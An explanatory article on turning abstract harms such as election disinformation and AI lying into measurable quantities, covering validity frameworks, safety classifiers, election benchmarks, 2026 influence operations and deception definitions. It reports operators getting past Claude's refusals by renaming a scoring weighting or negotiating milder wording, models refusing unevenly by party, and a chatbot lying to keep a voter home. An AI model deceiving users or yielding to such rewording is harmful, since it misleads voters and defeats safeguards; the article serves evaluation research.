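# Turning abstract harms such as election disinformation into quantities an AI safety system can check

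## What does it take to turn a harm into something a system can check?

Measurement in AI safety means scoring what an AI system does so that people or other software can act on the scores. Some of the harms that developers, regulators and researchers want to score are concrete, such as a program that deletes a user's files. Others are abstract, such as lying, manipulation, election disinformation and the destabilisation of a country's politics. Their harm depends on meaning, intent and consequences, which nobody can observe directly in the text or images a system produces. Before a safety system can check for such a harm, somebody has to choose something observable to stand in for it and decide how to count it.

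Malware is easy to check for. An antivirus scanner computes a file's hash, a short string derived from its contents, and looks it up in a list of hashes of known malicious files. If the hash is on the list, the file can be treated as identical to the known malicious one, and nobody has to interpret its contents.

No such list settles whether the message "Polling stations close at six tonight" is election disinformation, because that depends on its truth, intent, audience and effect, which can all vary while the wording stays the same. The message may be true in one county and false in the next. A voter who misread a leaflet may pass it on in good faith, or a campaign operative may send it to keep people at home. It may reach thousands of people who have already voted, or a few hundred who haven't and then stay home because of it.

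CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar distinction in its framework for recording AI harms. It defines tangible harm as observable, verifiable and definitive, and intangible harm as harm that nobody can observe directly or that has no material effect. Records of tangible harm are more consistent and less noisy because people can see what they are recording. Social scientists call a quantity that nobody can measure directly a "construct". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which people can measure directly. When a harm is a construct, evaluators measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for it.

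### From a word to a score

Political scientists faced this problem with words such as "democracy" long before AI researchers did. Adcock and Collier (2002), in *Measurement Validity*, set out four levels that lead from an idea to a number. The background concept is the broad range of meanings people attach to a word. The systematised concept is the one explicit definition that researchers choose from that range to measure. The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces a score, such as a classifier, a survey or instructions for human raters. The fourth level is the scores.

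The levels separate two kinds of disagreement. Suppose an index gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when its dominant party lost the presidency, and a critic objects. The critic may think that the index applies its own definition badly, or that the definition omits something democracy requires, such as a degree of social equality. Better measurement under the same definition would not resolve the second objection. Adcock and Collier count only the first as a question of measurement validity.

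Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied the framework to generative AI. They call the three steps down through its levels systematisation, operationalisation and application, and add a fourth process, interrogation, in which evaluators ask whether the scores mean what they should. Unlike Adcock and Collier, they question the definition as well as the instrument.

Wallach and colleagues use demeaning language as their worked example. The background concept covers every social group and every sense in which a text might demean one. To narrow it, they pick some groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and borrow a definition from the researcher Su Lin Blodgett: text with "dehumanizing or offensive associations", or text that otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two raters could still disagree about many sentences, because this definition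 gives them nothing specific to look for. So Wallach and colleagues break it down into patterns that a reader can find in the text: equating a group with an animal, calling for its members to be treated like animals, or equating the group with an object or a disease.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) list many such patterns in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. They sort demeaning statements by whether they stigmatise a group, mark it as other, reduce it to one feature or dehumanise it. Even saying that the members of a group "are so brave in the face of so much adversity" counts as demeaning, because it reduces them to a flattering trait. A tool that looked only for hostile words would miss it.

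Each pattern then gets an indicator, a variable that holds the number of times the pattern occurs in one output. If there are K patterns with counts n₁ to n_K, the demeaning content of an output is

n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K

and the total for a batch of outputs is the sum over the batch. All of this still happens on paper. To operationalise it, evaluators need somebody or something to do the counting. Sociolinguists are practised at spotting linguistic patterns, members of the groups bring experience that sociolinguists may lack, and crowdworkers cost least but need more training. Whoever does the work needs guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and pilot rounds to bring out ambiguities.

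*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and shorter treatment, uses the same definition but replaces the human counters with a trained classifier that marks the patterns as present or absent in each output. If an output compares a group to animals five times, the human counters give it a 5, while the classifier only marks the pattern as present.

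Evaluators often have to return to a higher level after interrogation. A colleague may notice that the patterns leave out common slurs. A disabled person may object that calling disabled people "inspirational" belongs on the list. An audit may find a bug that drops one indicator from the sum. The two omissions are faults in the definition and the bug is a fault in the instrument, so different people have to fix them.

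The final scores measure only what the system wrote, not how it affected readers. Corvi and colleagues separate a system's behaviour from its real-world impact. One harm they class as an impact is the loss of people's ability to take part in public debate and so in democratic decisions. They conclude that nobody can measure this harm from system outputs alone, and that doing so would probably take studies of human behaviour over time, under different experimental conditions. Much of what people fear from election disinformation is this kind of harm.

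### What the number counts

Even a careful definition does not fix a score. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, write every measurement task in one form:

*measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]*

One of their examples is the prevalence (amount) of stereotyping (concept) in the outputs of a conversational search system (instances) across its current US deployment (population). They argue that all four parts need the care that critics usually demand only for the concept.

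Suppose a chatbot answers questions about voting, and the concept to be measured is false statements about how, when or where to vote. If evaluators find 20 replies containing such a statement in 10,000 ordinary conversations, the prevalence is 0.2 per cent.

- If the amount is the number of false statements instead of the share of bad replies, the result might be 50, since one bad reply can hold several.
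- If the concept also covers true statements arranged so as to mislead, 20 bad replies might become 35.
- If an instance is the reply together with the question, some innocent-looking replies change status. "Yes, that's right" is harmless by itself and false after "Can I vote by text message?"
- If the population is a set of prompts from red-teamers, testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, the rate might be 30 per cent.

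None of these numbers is wrong, but a headline such as "30 per cent unsafe" doesn't show what was measured. Chouldechova and colleagues warn about the population slot in particular, because an evaluator who uses red-teaming samples to estimate how common a harm is in typical use will probably overestimate it vastly. The error can also distort comparisons between systems. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) combined failure rates from tests with estimates of how often the relevant situations occur in real use. They found that systems with similar test scores can differ about tenfold in the risk those scores imply.

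### The step that evaluators skip

Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their main examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping (a benchmark is a standard set of test items with a scoring rule). Both give only a high-level definition of a stereotype and rely on crowdworkers to fill in the rest from their own understanding. Crowdworkers may disagree, for example, about whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, but the benchmark adds up their answers regardless.

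Hate speech shows why it matters to write down what a harm means before measuring it. Wallach and colleagues contrast a practical definition, speech that promotes violence, with a normative one, speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. A post arguing that some minority should never have received the vote would count as hate speech only under the normative definition. If evaluators don't write down which definition they mean, the choice is still built into the measurement instrument, where few people outside machine learning could find or challenge it.

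For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmarks (78.2 per cent) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of the definitions concerned something with many possible definitions or no clear one. Benchmarks for alignment, with targets such as "harmlessness", often fell into that group. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are themselves imperfect measurements, since agreement between reviewers was only moderate on the 46 papers that two of them read.

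The record looks worse for safety benchmarks, although Yu and colleagues asked a stricter question. In their review of 210 safety benchmarks, 38 per cent grounded their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Some 79 per cent used a pass-or-fail rate as their main or only metric, which counts a clumsy insult and usable instructions for violence as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Most benchmarks, 81 per cent, tested only for risks that their builders knew about and had specified in advance.

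Yu and colleagues describe the typical safety score as a proxy of a proxy. Developers first reduce the harm to a set of test prompts, then reduce the system's responses to a number. Neither step is guaranteed to keep the score proportional to the harm. If a developer lowers a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23, users do not necessarily encounter half as much harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to what users experience.

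Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of fairness, privacy, transparency and other ethical principles from 257 articles. About 27 per cent came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those included any discussion of where to set a threshold. In no case had researchers traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or a dataset, to a harm that users later experienced. Most important for elections, none of the 205 measures of harm to society at large addressed political or civic harm; all of them concerned loss of information or environmental damage. This left people building election tests with little they could reuse, though the gap may have narrowed since August 2023, the cutoff for the main database search.

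Researchers skip systematisation partly because it is difficult and takes a lot of work. They must put into words what they grasp only by intuition, map cases that may have no natural end, and write a definition precise enough to settle cases without excluding clear examples. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tested whether a language model could do some of this work. The model produced structured definitions made of patterns with slots. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric reads roughly "text that refers to [target group] and conveys [hate expression] toward it", and each slot has a list of permitted values, such as religion or slur.

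An expert then scored each definition from 1 (lowest) to 5. For hate-based rhetoric, the model's two definitions and a reference version that the researchers had translated from published work all scored 1 for clarity. The reference version also scored 1 for how easily it could be connected to observable text and for how finely it divided the concept. For digital empathy, the study's other concept, the model's simplest version scored 4 for clarity and the reference scored 2. Each concept had only one expert, and both experts were co-authors, so the scores cannot rank the methods. They do suggest that a published account of a harm can need much more work before a rater could apply it.

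Another approach is to involve people who know the harm firsthand. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) explores how community members can help write the definition as a rubric. An LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to score another system's outputs, can then apply that rubric.

### Where scores go, and how they err

Whether a score is good enough depends on how it is used. A filter scores each request before it reaches the model, or each reply before it reaches the user, and blocks any that cross a threshold, so it has to run automatically and almost instantly. A test before release can take weeks. Evaluators run the model on a set of prompts, score the replies and compare the result with a level the developer chose in advance.

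Developers can also use the score to train the model to produce outputs that score better. The model can then learn to exploit any gap between the score and the harm. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. The most demanding use is in a formal verifier, a program that tries to prove that a system satisfies a safety specification, which is a property stated precisely enough to leave nothing to a reader's judgement. A monitor checks a system already in public use. Rismani and colleagues describe measures in this role as feedback that lets people step in when conditions drift towards harm.

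Wallach and colleagues argue that evidence for an instrument's validity in one context does not carry over to another. In their example, a count of demeaning phrases may work well for studying a system's behaviour, but using it as a filter could block replies to disabled people who ask for help writing about their own lives.

Filters make two kinds of mistake. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a filter screens 1,000 messages and that careful readers using an agreed definition judge 100 of them to be election disinformation.

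| | Readers: disinformation | Readers: not disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 80 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) |
| Filter passes | 20 (false negatives) | 860 (true negatives) |

A false positive is a harmless message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Precision is the share of blocked messages that are harmful, here 80 / (80 + 40), or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter blocks, here 80 / (80 + 20), or 80 per cent. (Yu and colleagues follow measurement scientists in using "precision" to mean the stability of repeated measurements.) Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Many false positives are acceptable in a monitor that passes suspicious messages to human reviewers, but not in a filter that silently deletes political speech. Precision falls as the harm becomes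 rarer, even if the filter stays the same.

Calculating precision and recall means treating the readers' verdicts as correct. Wallach and colleagues argue that checking an instrument against a labelled dataset, which some evaluators consider sufficient validation, reflects only one very narrow notion of validity. A filter that matched every verdict would score 100 per cent on both measures and still repeat every omission in the definition the readers used.

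## How is election disinformation broken into parts that can be scored?

Definitions of disinformation usually cover both the message and the person who sends it. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024) use the word to mean false information spread to deceive. By that definition, an honest mistake about when the polls close is not disinformation.

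AI companies also look for influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to shift opinion or political outcomes through fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide their identity or intentions. This definition doesn't require false statements, so a network of fake personas could meet it while posting only true ones.

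"Election disinformation" therefore bundles several properties, and a case can have some without the others. The table separates seven of them.

| Component | Evidence that would settle it | Does a model's output contain that evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading claim | Official notices, records and other sources from the time | It contains the claim, but rarely the evidence |
| Subject (voting procedure, candidate or result) | The wording of the message | Usually |
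| Intent to deceive | Instructions, internal messages, what the sender knew | No, though the user's prompts may hold some |
| Fabricated identity | Who really controls the account or byline | It shows the persona, but not who is behind it |
| Coordination | Timing, shared infrastructure and similar posts across accounts | No |
| Reach | Views, shares and republication by other outlets | No |
| Effect | Experiments, surveys or voting data with a comparison group | No |

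A checker can normally tell a post's subject from its text, but has to look elsewhere to decide whether its claim is false. Human fact-checkers consult official and other sources. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (Yajima, Oka and Okubo, 2026) points out that they cover only posts that have spread widely or seem likely to matter. Automated systems can cover more, but they make mistakes that people can exploit. Someone with a false story can resubmit it with small changes until the system returns "true", then post the verdict as an endorsement. If a system wrongly passed 2 per cent of such versions, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 64 per cent.

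Evidence of intent tends to appear in what people write privately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's Claude models, describes an operator in Bangladesh who used Claude to mass-produce false news in Bengali. The operator's internal communications included the line "no one knows the news is fake", but the published stories contained no such admission.

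Investigators can detect coordination only by comparing outputs. Anthropic traced about 70 news websites to a French advertising agency. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. A reader who saw only one of those articles would have had no reason to suspect the other sites. The network also attributed its articles to journalists who did not exist.

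Reach and effect come later still, after the text has left the company that generated it. The effect may be something other than a changed vote. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a voting-rights group at New York University, as saying that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation.

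### What the working definitions keep

Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* documents a language model that developers can use to filter prompts and replies. The model sorts unsafe content into 14 hazard categories, one of them for elections. That category covers replies with "factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes", such as a wrong date, polling place or method of voting. The same wording appears in NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* (2025), which documents the filter's successor.

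This definition keeps only the false claim and one kind of subject from the table. Because intent doesn't matter, a chatbot's mistake about a registration deadline counts as much as a deliberate lie. That suits a filter meant to keep wrong information from voters. But a false story about a candidate's private life falls outside the elections category, though it may fall under Llama Guard's defamation category, which covers verifiably false statements likely to injure a living person's reputation. A false story that flatters a candidate fits neither category.

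Llama Guard's score is the probability that the model assigns to the "unsafe" verdict at the start of its answer. A higher score indicates greater confidence in that verdict, not that the message contains more errors or would keep more people from voting.

Meta says that judging the elections category may require factual, up-to-date knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where this hazard matters a lot. If a county moved a polling station last week, a model's older training data won't include the change. On Meta's internal English test, Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 score of 0.939 (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1) and wrongly flagged 4.0 per cent of harmless replies. Those figures pool the hazard categories, so they don't measure how well the filter handles elections.

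The laboratories' usage policies cover more of the table. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), users may not use Claude for deceptive campaigning, voter fraud or interference with voting systems. They also may not use it to make fake digital content to sway political debate, or to mislead people about the voting process. "Misleading" is wider than Meta's "factually incorrect", since a true statement can mislead. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) describes a similar Google ban on content that misleads voters about how, when and where to vote.

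OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits election interference, "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting) and deception about the origin of AI-generated content. It also prohibits scaled campaign messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if the messages are true and the campaign signs them. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT for human-directed work such as planning, translation and internal briefings.

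These policies are, at best, loosely systematised concepts. Somebody still has to decide what counts as "deceptive" or "scaled" before a classifier can detect it. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to detect signs of violations and a team of investigators to look for coordinated abuse. The investigators can therefore use evidence that no single reply contains.

### DisElect: scoring compliance

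In 2024, Williams and colleagues introduced DisElect, a test set that measures whether a model will help with an election disinformation operation in the United Kingdom. It contains 2,200 prompts that they class as malicious and 50 ordinary questions about elections. Half the malicious prompts involve claims about voting procedure, such as "library cards are a valid form of voter ID", and the other half involve claims about Members of Parliament (MPs), such as that an MP misused campaign funds.

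The prompts follow four stages of an operation: write a news article, create a social media account, post a reaction to the news and reply in agreement. The researchers wrote a template for each stage and filled in the blanks. For voting procedure, they combined 4 claims, 50 towns and 2 political personas:

- 4 × 50 = 200 news articles
- 50 × 2 = 100 account biographies
- 4 × 50 × 2 = 400 reactions
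- 4 × 50 × 2 = 400 replies

That makes 1,100 prompts, but only four different claims. If a model recognises that library cards are not valid ID in one town, it will probably recognise it in the other 49.

An LLM judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, classified each response as a refusal, a soft refusal, incoherent text or compliance. In a soft refusal, the model doesn't decline but writes something more neutral than requested. Williams and colleagues labelled 100 responses by hand to check the judge. It identified 98 per cent of the refusals, and was right about 84 per cent of the responses it classified as refusals.

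Of the 13 models tested, released between 2019 and April 2024, only three explicitly refused more than 10 per cent of the prompts in any part of the test. Models that refused malicious prompts generally also refused some of the 50 ordinary questions. The three models were also more likely to refuse when the prompt specified a right-wing persona, and more likely to refuse stories about Labour MPs than about Conservative ones. A refusal rate alone would not have shown these patterns, and a developer who tried only to raise it might have ended up with a model that treats parties unequally.

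DisElect labels the prompts as malicious, and the judge checks only whether the model did as the prompt asked. The score doesn't measure whether a reply is false. DisElect acknowledges that much of the content could serve a campaign but "can appear anodyne at face value, or is not necessarily misleading". The clearest examples are the account prompts, which ask for the Twitter biography of a left-wing or right-wing resident of some town. A novelist might also want such a biography.

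The same study tried to score one part of fabricated identity: whether a fake persona passes as human. In three experiments, 2,340 participants labelled items as written by a human or by an AI. For nine of the 13 models, participants took the AI-written items for human more than half the time on average. The highest rate was 62 per cent, for Llama 3. This was a harder test for the models than fooling most social media users, because participants knew that some items were AI-written. The experiments didn't measure whether participants believed the claims.

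### What Anthropic's 2026 numbers measure

Anthropic published several election tests in April 2026. The simplest used 600 prompts: 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. A response was appropriate if the model declined a harmful request or helped with a legitimate one. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100 per cent of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent. Including legitimate requests addresses a problem that DisElect exposed, because a model that refused everything would score only 50 per cent.

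A perfect score still leaves room for failures. Let p be the true rate at which Opus 4.7 fails on harmful prompts of this kind. If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The true failure rate could be as high as about 1 per cent. At that rate, 100,000 similar harmful requests would produce about 1,000 failures. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1 per cent would take roughly 3,000 prompts without a failure.

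Sonnet's 99.8 per cent corresponds to one mistake in 600, assuming that each prompt was run once. If the mistake was on a harmful prompt, the upper limit for Sonnet's failure rate on those prompts rises from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If Sonnet instead refused a legitimate request, the limit stays at 1 per cent. The pooled score doesn't distinguish these cases.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent and typical. If many of the 300 are variations on a few requests, as in DisElect, they carry less information than 300 separate requests, and the true limit is higher. The limit applies only to prompts like those sampled. Anthropic modelled its prompts on how people actually talk to Claude about elections, which is sensible for measuring ordinary use but less informative about someone who rewrites a request after every refusal.

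In a separate test closer to that situation, Anthropic simulated conversations in which a bad actor works towards an influence operation over several turns. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90 per cent, so their failure rates were 6 and 10 per cent, far higher than for single prompts. Anthropic did not give the number of conversations, so the gap between the models is hard to interpret. The gap would be two conversations if each model had 50, and 40 if each had 1,000. When Anthropic deploys the models, it adds monitoring and a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), which should reduce the failure rate by an unknown amount.

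Before releasing Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task with training and safeguards in place, a result that measures their willingness. Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks without the safeguards, which measures capability. Anthropic judged that the models would still need substantial human direction in practice. Completing a task in such a test also doesn't mean that a real campaign would reach or persuade anyone.

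For questions about the US midterms, Opus 4.7 triggered a web search 92 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95 per cent of the time. Anthropic concludes that users are "consistently routed to up-to-date information", but the test recorded only whether a search ran. A search can return an outdated page, or the model can misread a good one. To measure errors about voting procedure, evaluators would have to compare the final answers with official information.

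### Cases that divide the definitions

A scorer who asks only whether a scene happened would treat obvious satire and a realistic fake alike. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes an AI-generated ad from Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan. It shows his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, hiding with other politicians in a Trojan horse draped in the words "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM", which nobody is likely to mistake for news footage. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes another AI-generated video, in which a realistic El-Sayed laughs at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Llama Guard's elections category would cover neither video, since they are not about how elections work. Anthropic's ban on "fake digital content" could cover both, depending on whether the company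 counts obvious satire as fake.

The videos differ in whether a viewer might take them for a record of a real event, and that varies from one viewer to the next. OpenAI avoids part of this judgement. In an October 2026 update, it said that it now turns requests for images of election interference, or images that may discourage voting, into cartoon-like illustrations. Whether a picture looks like a photograph is much easier to control than whether it is satire. But a cartoon can still give the wrong election date, so OpenAI's bans on interference and demobilization also apply to cartoons.

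True statistics cause the opposite problem because they can mislead voters. Suppose officials reject 3 of the 25 postal ballots from one small precinct, while the rate across the city is 0.4 per cent. A post that says "Officials threw out 12 per cent of postal ballots in our area" is accurate, but it may persuade people that voting by post is pointless. Meta's category doesn't cover the post because nothing in it is factually incorrect. Anthropic's and Google's rules against misleading voters could cover it, but only if the scorer has the citywide rate and a standard for which context a post must include.

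Whether a claim is true can also change over time. One of DisElect's prompts asks for a news article about how a named MP is under investigation for colluding with China. If the authorities later opened such an investigation, the test set would still class a request for an article about it as malicious. A scorer can reduce this problem by recording the date and judging the claim against the evidence available then. Even so, a claim meant to deceive can turn out to be true, as when someone invents a story that a polling station will close and a burst pipe then closes it. A scorer therefore needs to record truth and intent separately.

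When two candidates both claim victory during a recount, there may be no settled result to check their claims against. OpenAI shows vote counts from the Associated Press, a news agency, and treats election officials as the authority on certified results. A filter could apply the same rule by flagging posts that contradict a certified result. This filter couldn't flag false claims of victory before certification, when they may do the most damage. Where a government controls the election commission, the filter could also suppress accurate reports of fraud.

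Better analysis of the text cannot resolve the last case. Suppose a campaign volunteer who is a mother of two in Grand Rapids asks a chatbot to help with a post that begins "As a mother of two in Grand Rapids, I'm voting no". A troll farm, an organisation that pays people to post under false identities, asks for the same words. A classifier that uses only the text must give both requests the same score. If 5 per cent of the people who ask for the post are trolls, allowing it lets all of them through, and blocking it stops 19 honest users for every troll.

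The company needs evidence about the user, such as other requests from the same account, payment details or signs that one person controls many accounts. An alternative is to check volume, as OpenAI's rule on scaled messaging does, since volume is easier to observe than honesty. But a genuine campaign can break that rule by producing thousands of truthful messages.

### What operators did with the models

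The operations that companies uncovered in 2026 included many tasks that a test of harmful prompts would not cover. Anthropic's report describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write articles for a radio station and to draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president. The operator also had Claude help score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scoring, the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and continued.

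The builders of a commercial platform that targeted voters in Malaysia used Claude to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies, manage about a thousand fake accounts and compile invented allegations against an opposition politician. Claude refused some requests, including one after it had identified a document as material for political defamation. The builders then negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability. A test that scored each reply separately could have counted those refusals as successes. The simulated conversations at least allow for this kind of persistence.

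Many of the operations' texts were also not simple falsehoods. The French agency's network had Claude rewrite real news with a political slant, sometimes in opposite directions for different audiences. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments claiming data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI calls the underlying debate legitimate and objects to the covert attempt to manipulate it.

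The operation with the greatest impact of any OpenAI has reported hardly fits a content test. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did not know who they worked for and did their research in good faith, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published was the employees' own work, not AI-generated text. The operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but they mainly used it to write internal reports, OpenAI said in a passage quoted in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026). A request to summarise the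 week's activities for a manager would look harmless in almost any set of test prompts.

OpenAI placed this operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads from 1 (lowest) to 6. Politicians in several countries had apparently commented on its material. The operators' reports were poor evidence of its success, because they had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. An Iranian operation in the same report reached Category 4 by placing nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets under seven invented bylines. Anthropic put both the Malaysian platform and the French network in Category 2 and found no sign that either had spread to genuine audiences, although the French network had published at least 8,913 articles.

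These cases don't give a failure rate that can be compared with the 100 or 94 per cent from the tests. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found and says they aren't typical misuse. Nobody knows how many operators gave up after a refusal or escaped detection. Anthropic's report also names the Claude model families involved but doesn't specify which version each influence operation used, so the cases are not direct evidence against Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 4.6.

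### After the midterms

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a large public test of the safeguards, and there were warning signs beforehand. *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* (Myers, 2026) reports the Brennan Center's finding that popular chatbots generally pushed back on election conspiracy theories but regularly created text, images and videos that could undermine confidence in elections. *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026), Political Wire's excerpt of an Atlantic article, reports that researchers had got several chatbots to produce realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. Anthropic's scores come from text prompts given to Claude, so these findings don't contradict them, but the findings show how much a good score depends on the systems, formats and prompts tested.

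OpenAI and Anthropic both set up election "war rooms". Staff in OpenAI's examined prompts that automated systems had flagged as attempts to create false election content. Shortly before the midterms, Myers reported that OpenAI had not yet disclosed any operation aimed specifically at them.

The election then passed without major disruption, and El-Sayed beat Rogers. CNA reports that foreign campaigns struggled to find an audience. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts drew attention mostly from within their own circles. Russia's long-running Doppelgänger operation produced more than 150,000 posts on X in early October, aimed at American, Israeli and French audiences. In the United States, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 AI-generated ads backed by more than $187 million. Over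 90 per cent of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR.

The results don't measure how well the ads or the safeguards worked. El-Sayed might have won by a larger or smaller margin without the ads, and one result can't show which. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that it was "still too early to say" whether the safeguards had worked, because researchers depend on social media companies for the data. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist also in Singapore, said some attempts may come to light much later.

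About 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election, according to a University of California San Diego poll reported by NHPR. Surveys like this measure public concern rather than the effect of deepfakes, since people can worry about them even if none changed a vote.

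## How can lying be scored?

Disinformation differs from an honest mistake in what the sender knows and wants, which is rarely clear from the text. Lying poses the same problem on a smaller scale, with one speaker and one statement. If a chatbot tells a voter that the polls close at six, an evaluator deciding whether it lied might ask whether the statement is false, whether the chatbot believes it is false, and whether the chatbot intends the voter to believe it.

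Only the last two matter under the definition of lying that *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) takes from the philosopher James Mahon. A liar states something he believes to be false and intends the hearer to accept it as true. The lie may turn out to be true if he has the facts wrong. The table assumes that the chatbot always wants the voter to believe what it says.

| | Chatbot believes the statement | Chatbot believes it is false |
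|---|---|---|
| **Statement is true** | Honest and accurate | A lie that happens to be true |
| **Statement is false** | Honest mistake | Ordinary lie |

An accuracy test checks whether statements are true, not whether the speaker believes them, so an honest mistake and an ordinary lie get the same mark. A developer who teaches a model more facts will raise its accuracy score, even if the model is still just as likely to lie. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present such tests as measures of honesty.

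### A causal definition of deception

Deception is wider than lying because a speaker can create a false belief without saying anything false. Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, define it for a speaker S, a target T and a proposition φ. S deceives T about φ if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision
- T believes φ, and φ is false
- S does not believe φ

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) turns these conditions into an algorithm that checks each possible setting of a small game.

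The definition infers belief and intention from what an agent would do in other circumstances. An agent believes φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would act differently after observing that φ is false. It intends an outcome if some other course of action would serve the agent at least as well if that outcome were guaranteed anyway.

Suppose the polls close at eight, but a chatbot whose goal is to keep a voter at home tells the voter they close at six. If the chatbot had to get the voter to the polls, it would book a car for half past seven, so it doesn't believe its own statement. If the voter were certain to stay at home anyway, the chatbot could do just as well by giving the right time. It therefore gave the wrong time to keep the voter at home. If the voter believes the chatbot and doesn't vote, all the conditions hold.

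To run this check, an evaluator needs a causal model of the situation, both agents' policies, the speaker's goals and an alternative policy for comparison. Researchers have all of these for a game they wrote themselves, but nobody has them for a commercial chatbot. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that observers can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because they can guess that it wants food or safety. With a language model, observers are unsure about both its goals and its beliefs.

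### How MASK tests for lies

MASK, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, avoids most of these demands. Its scenarios include the intention to mislead, so the scoring only has to establish whether a model contradicts its own belief. It has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private so that developers cannot train on them.

Each example centres on a proposition with a blank to fill, such as "UK polling stations {do / do not} accept library cards as ID" (an invented one in MASK's format). The test then runs as follows:

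1. Evaluators give the model a prompt that makes lying useful. It might cast the model as a campaign's press officer and ask for a post about voter ID.
2. In a neutral setting, they ask the model directly, three times, whether polling stations accept library cards. If the answers agree, they ask two related questions. If those answers fit as well, the evaluators record the shared answer as the model's belief, B.
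3. An LLM judge reads the press officer's post and works out which version of the proposition it asserts. This is the statement, S. Vague wording such as "some people say" doesn't count as an assertion.
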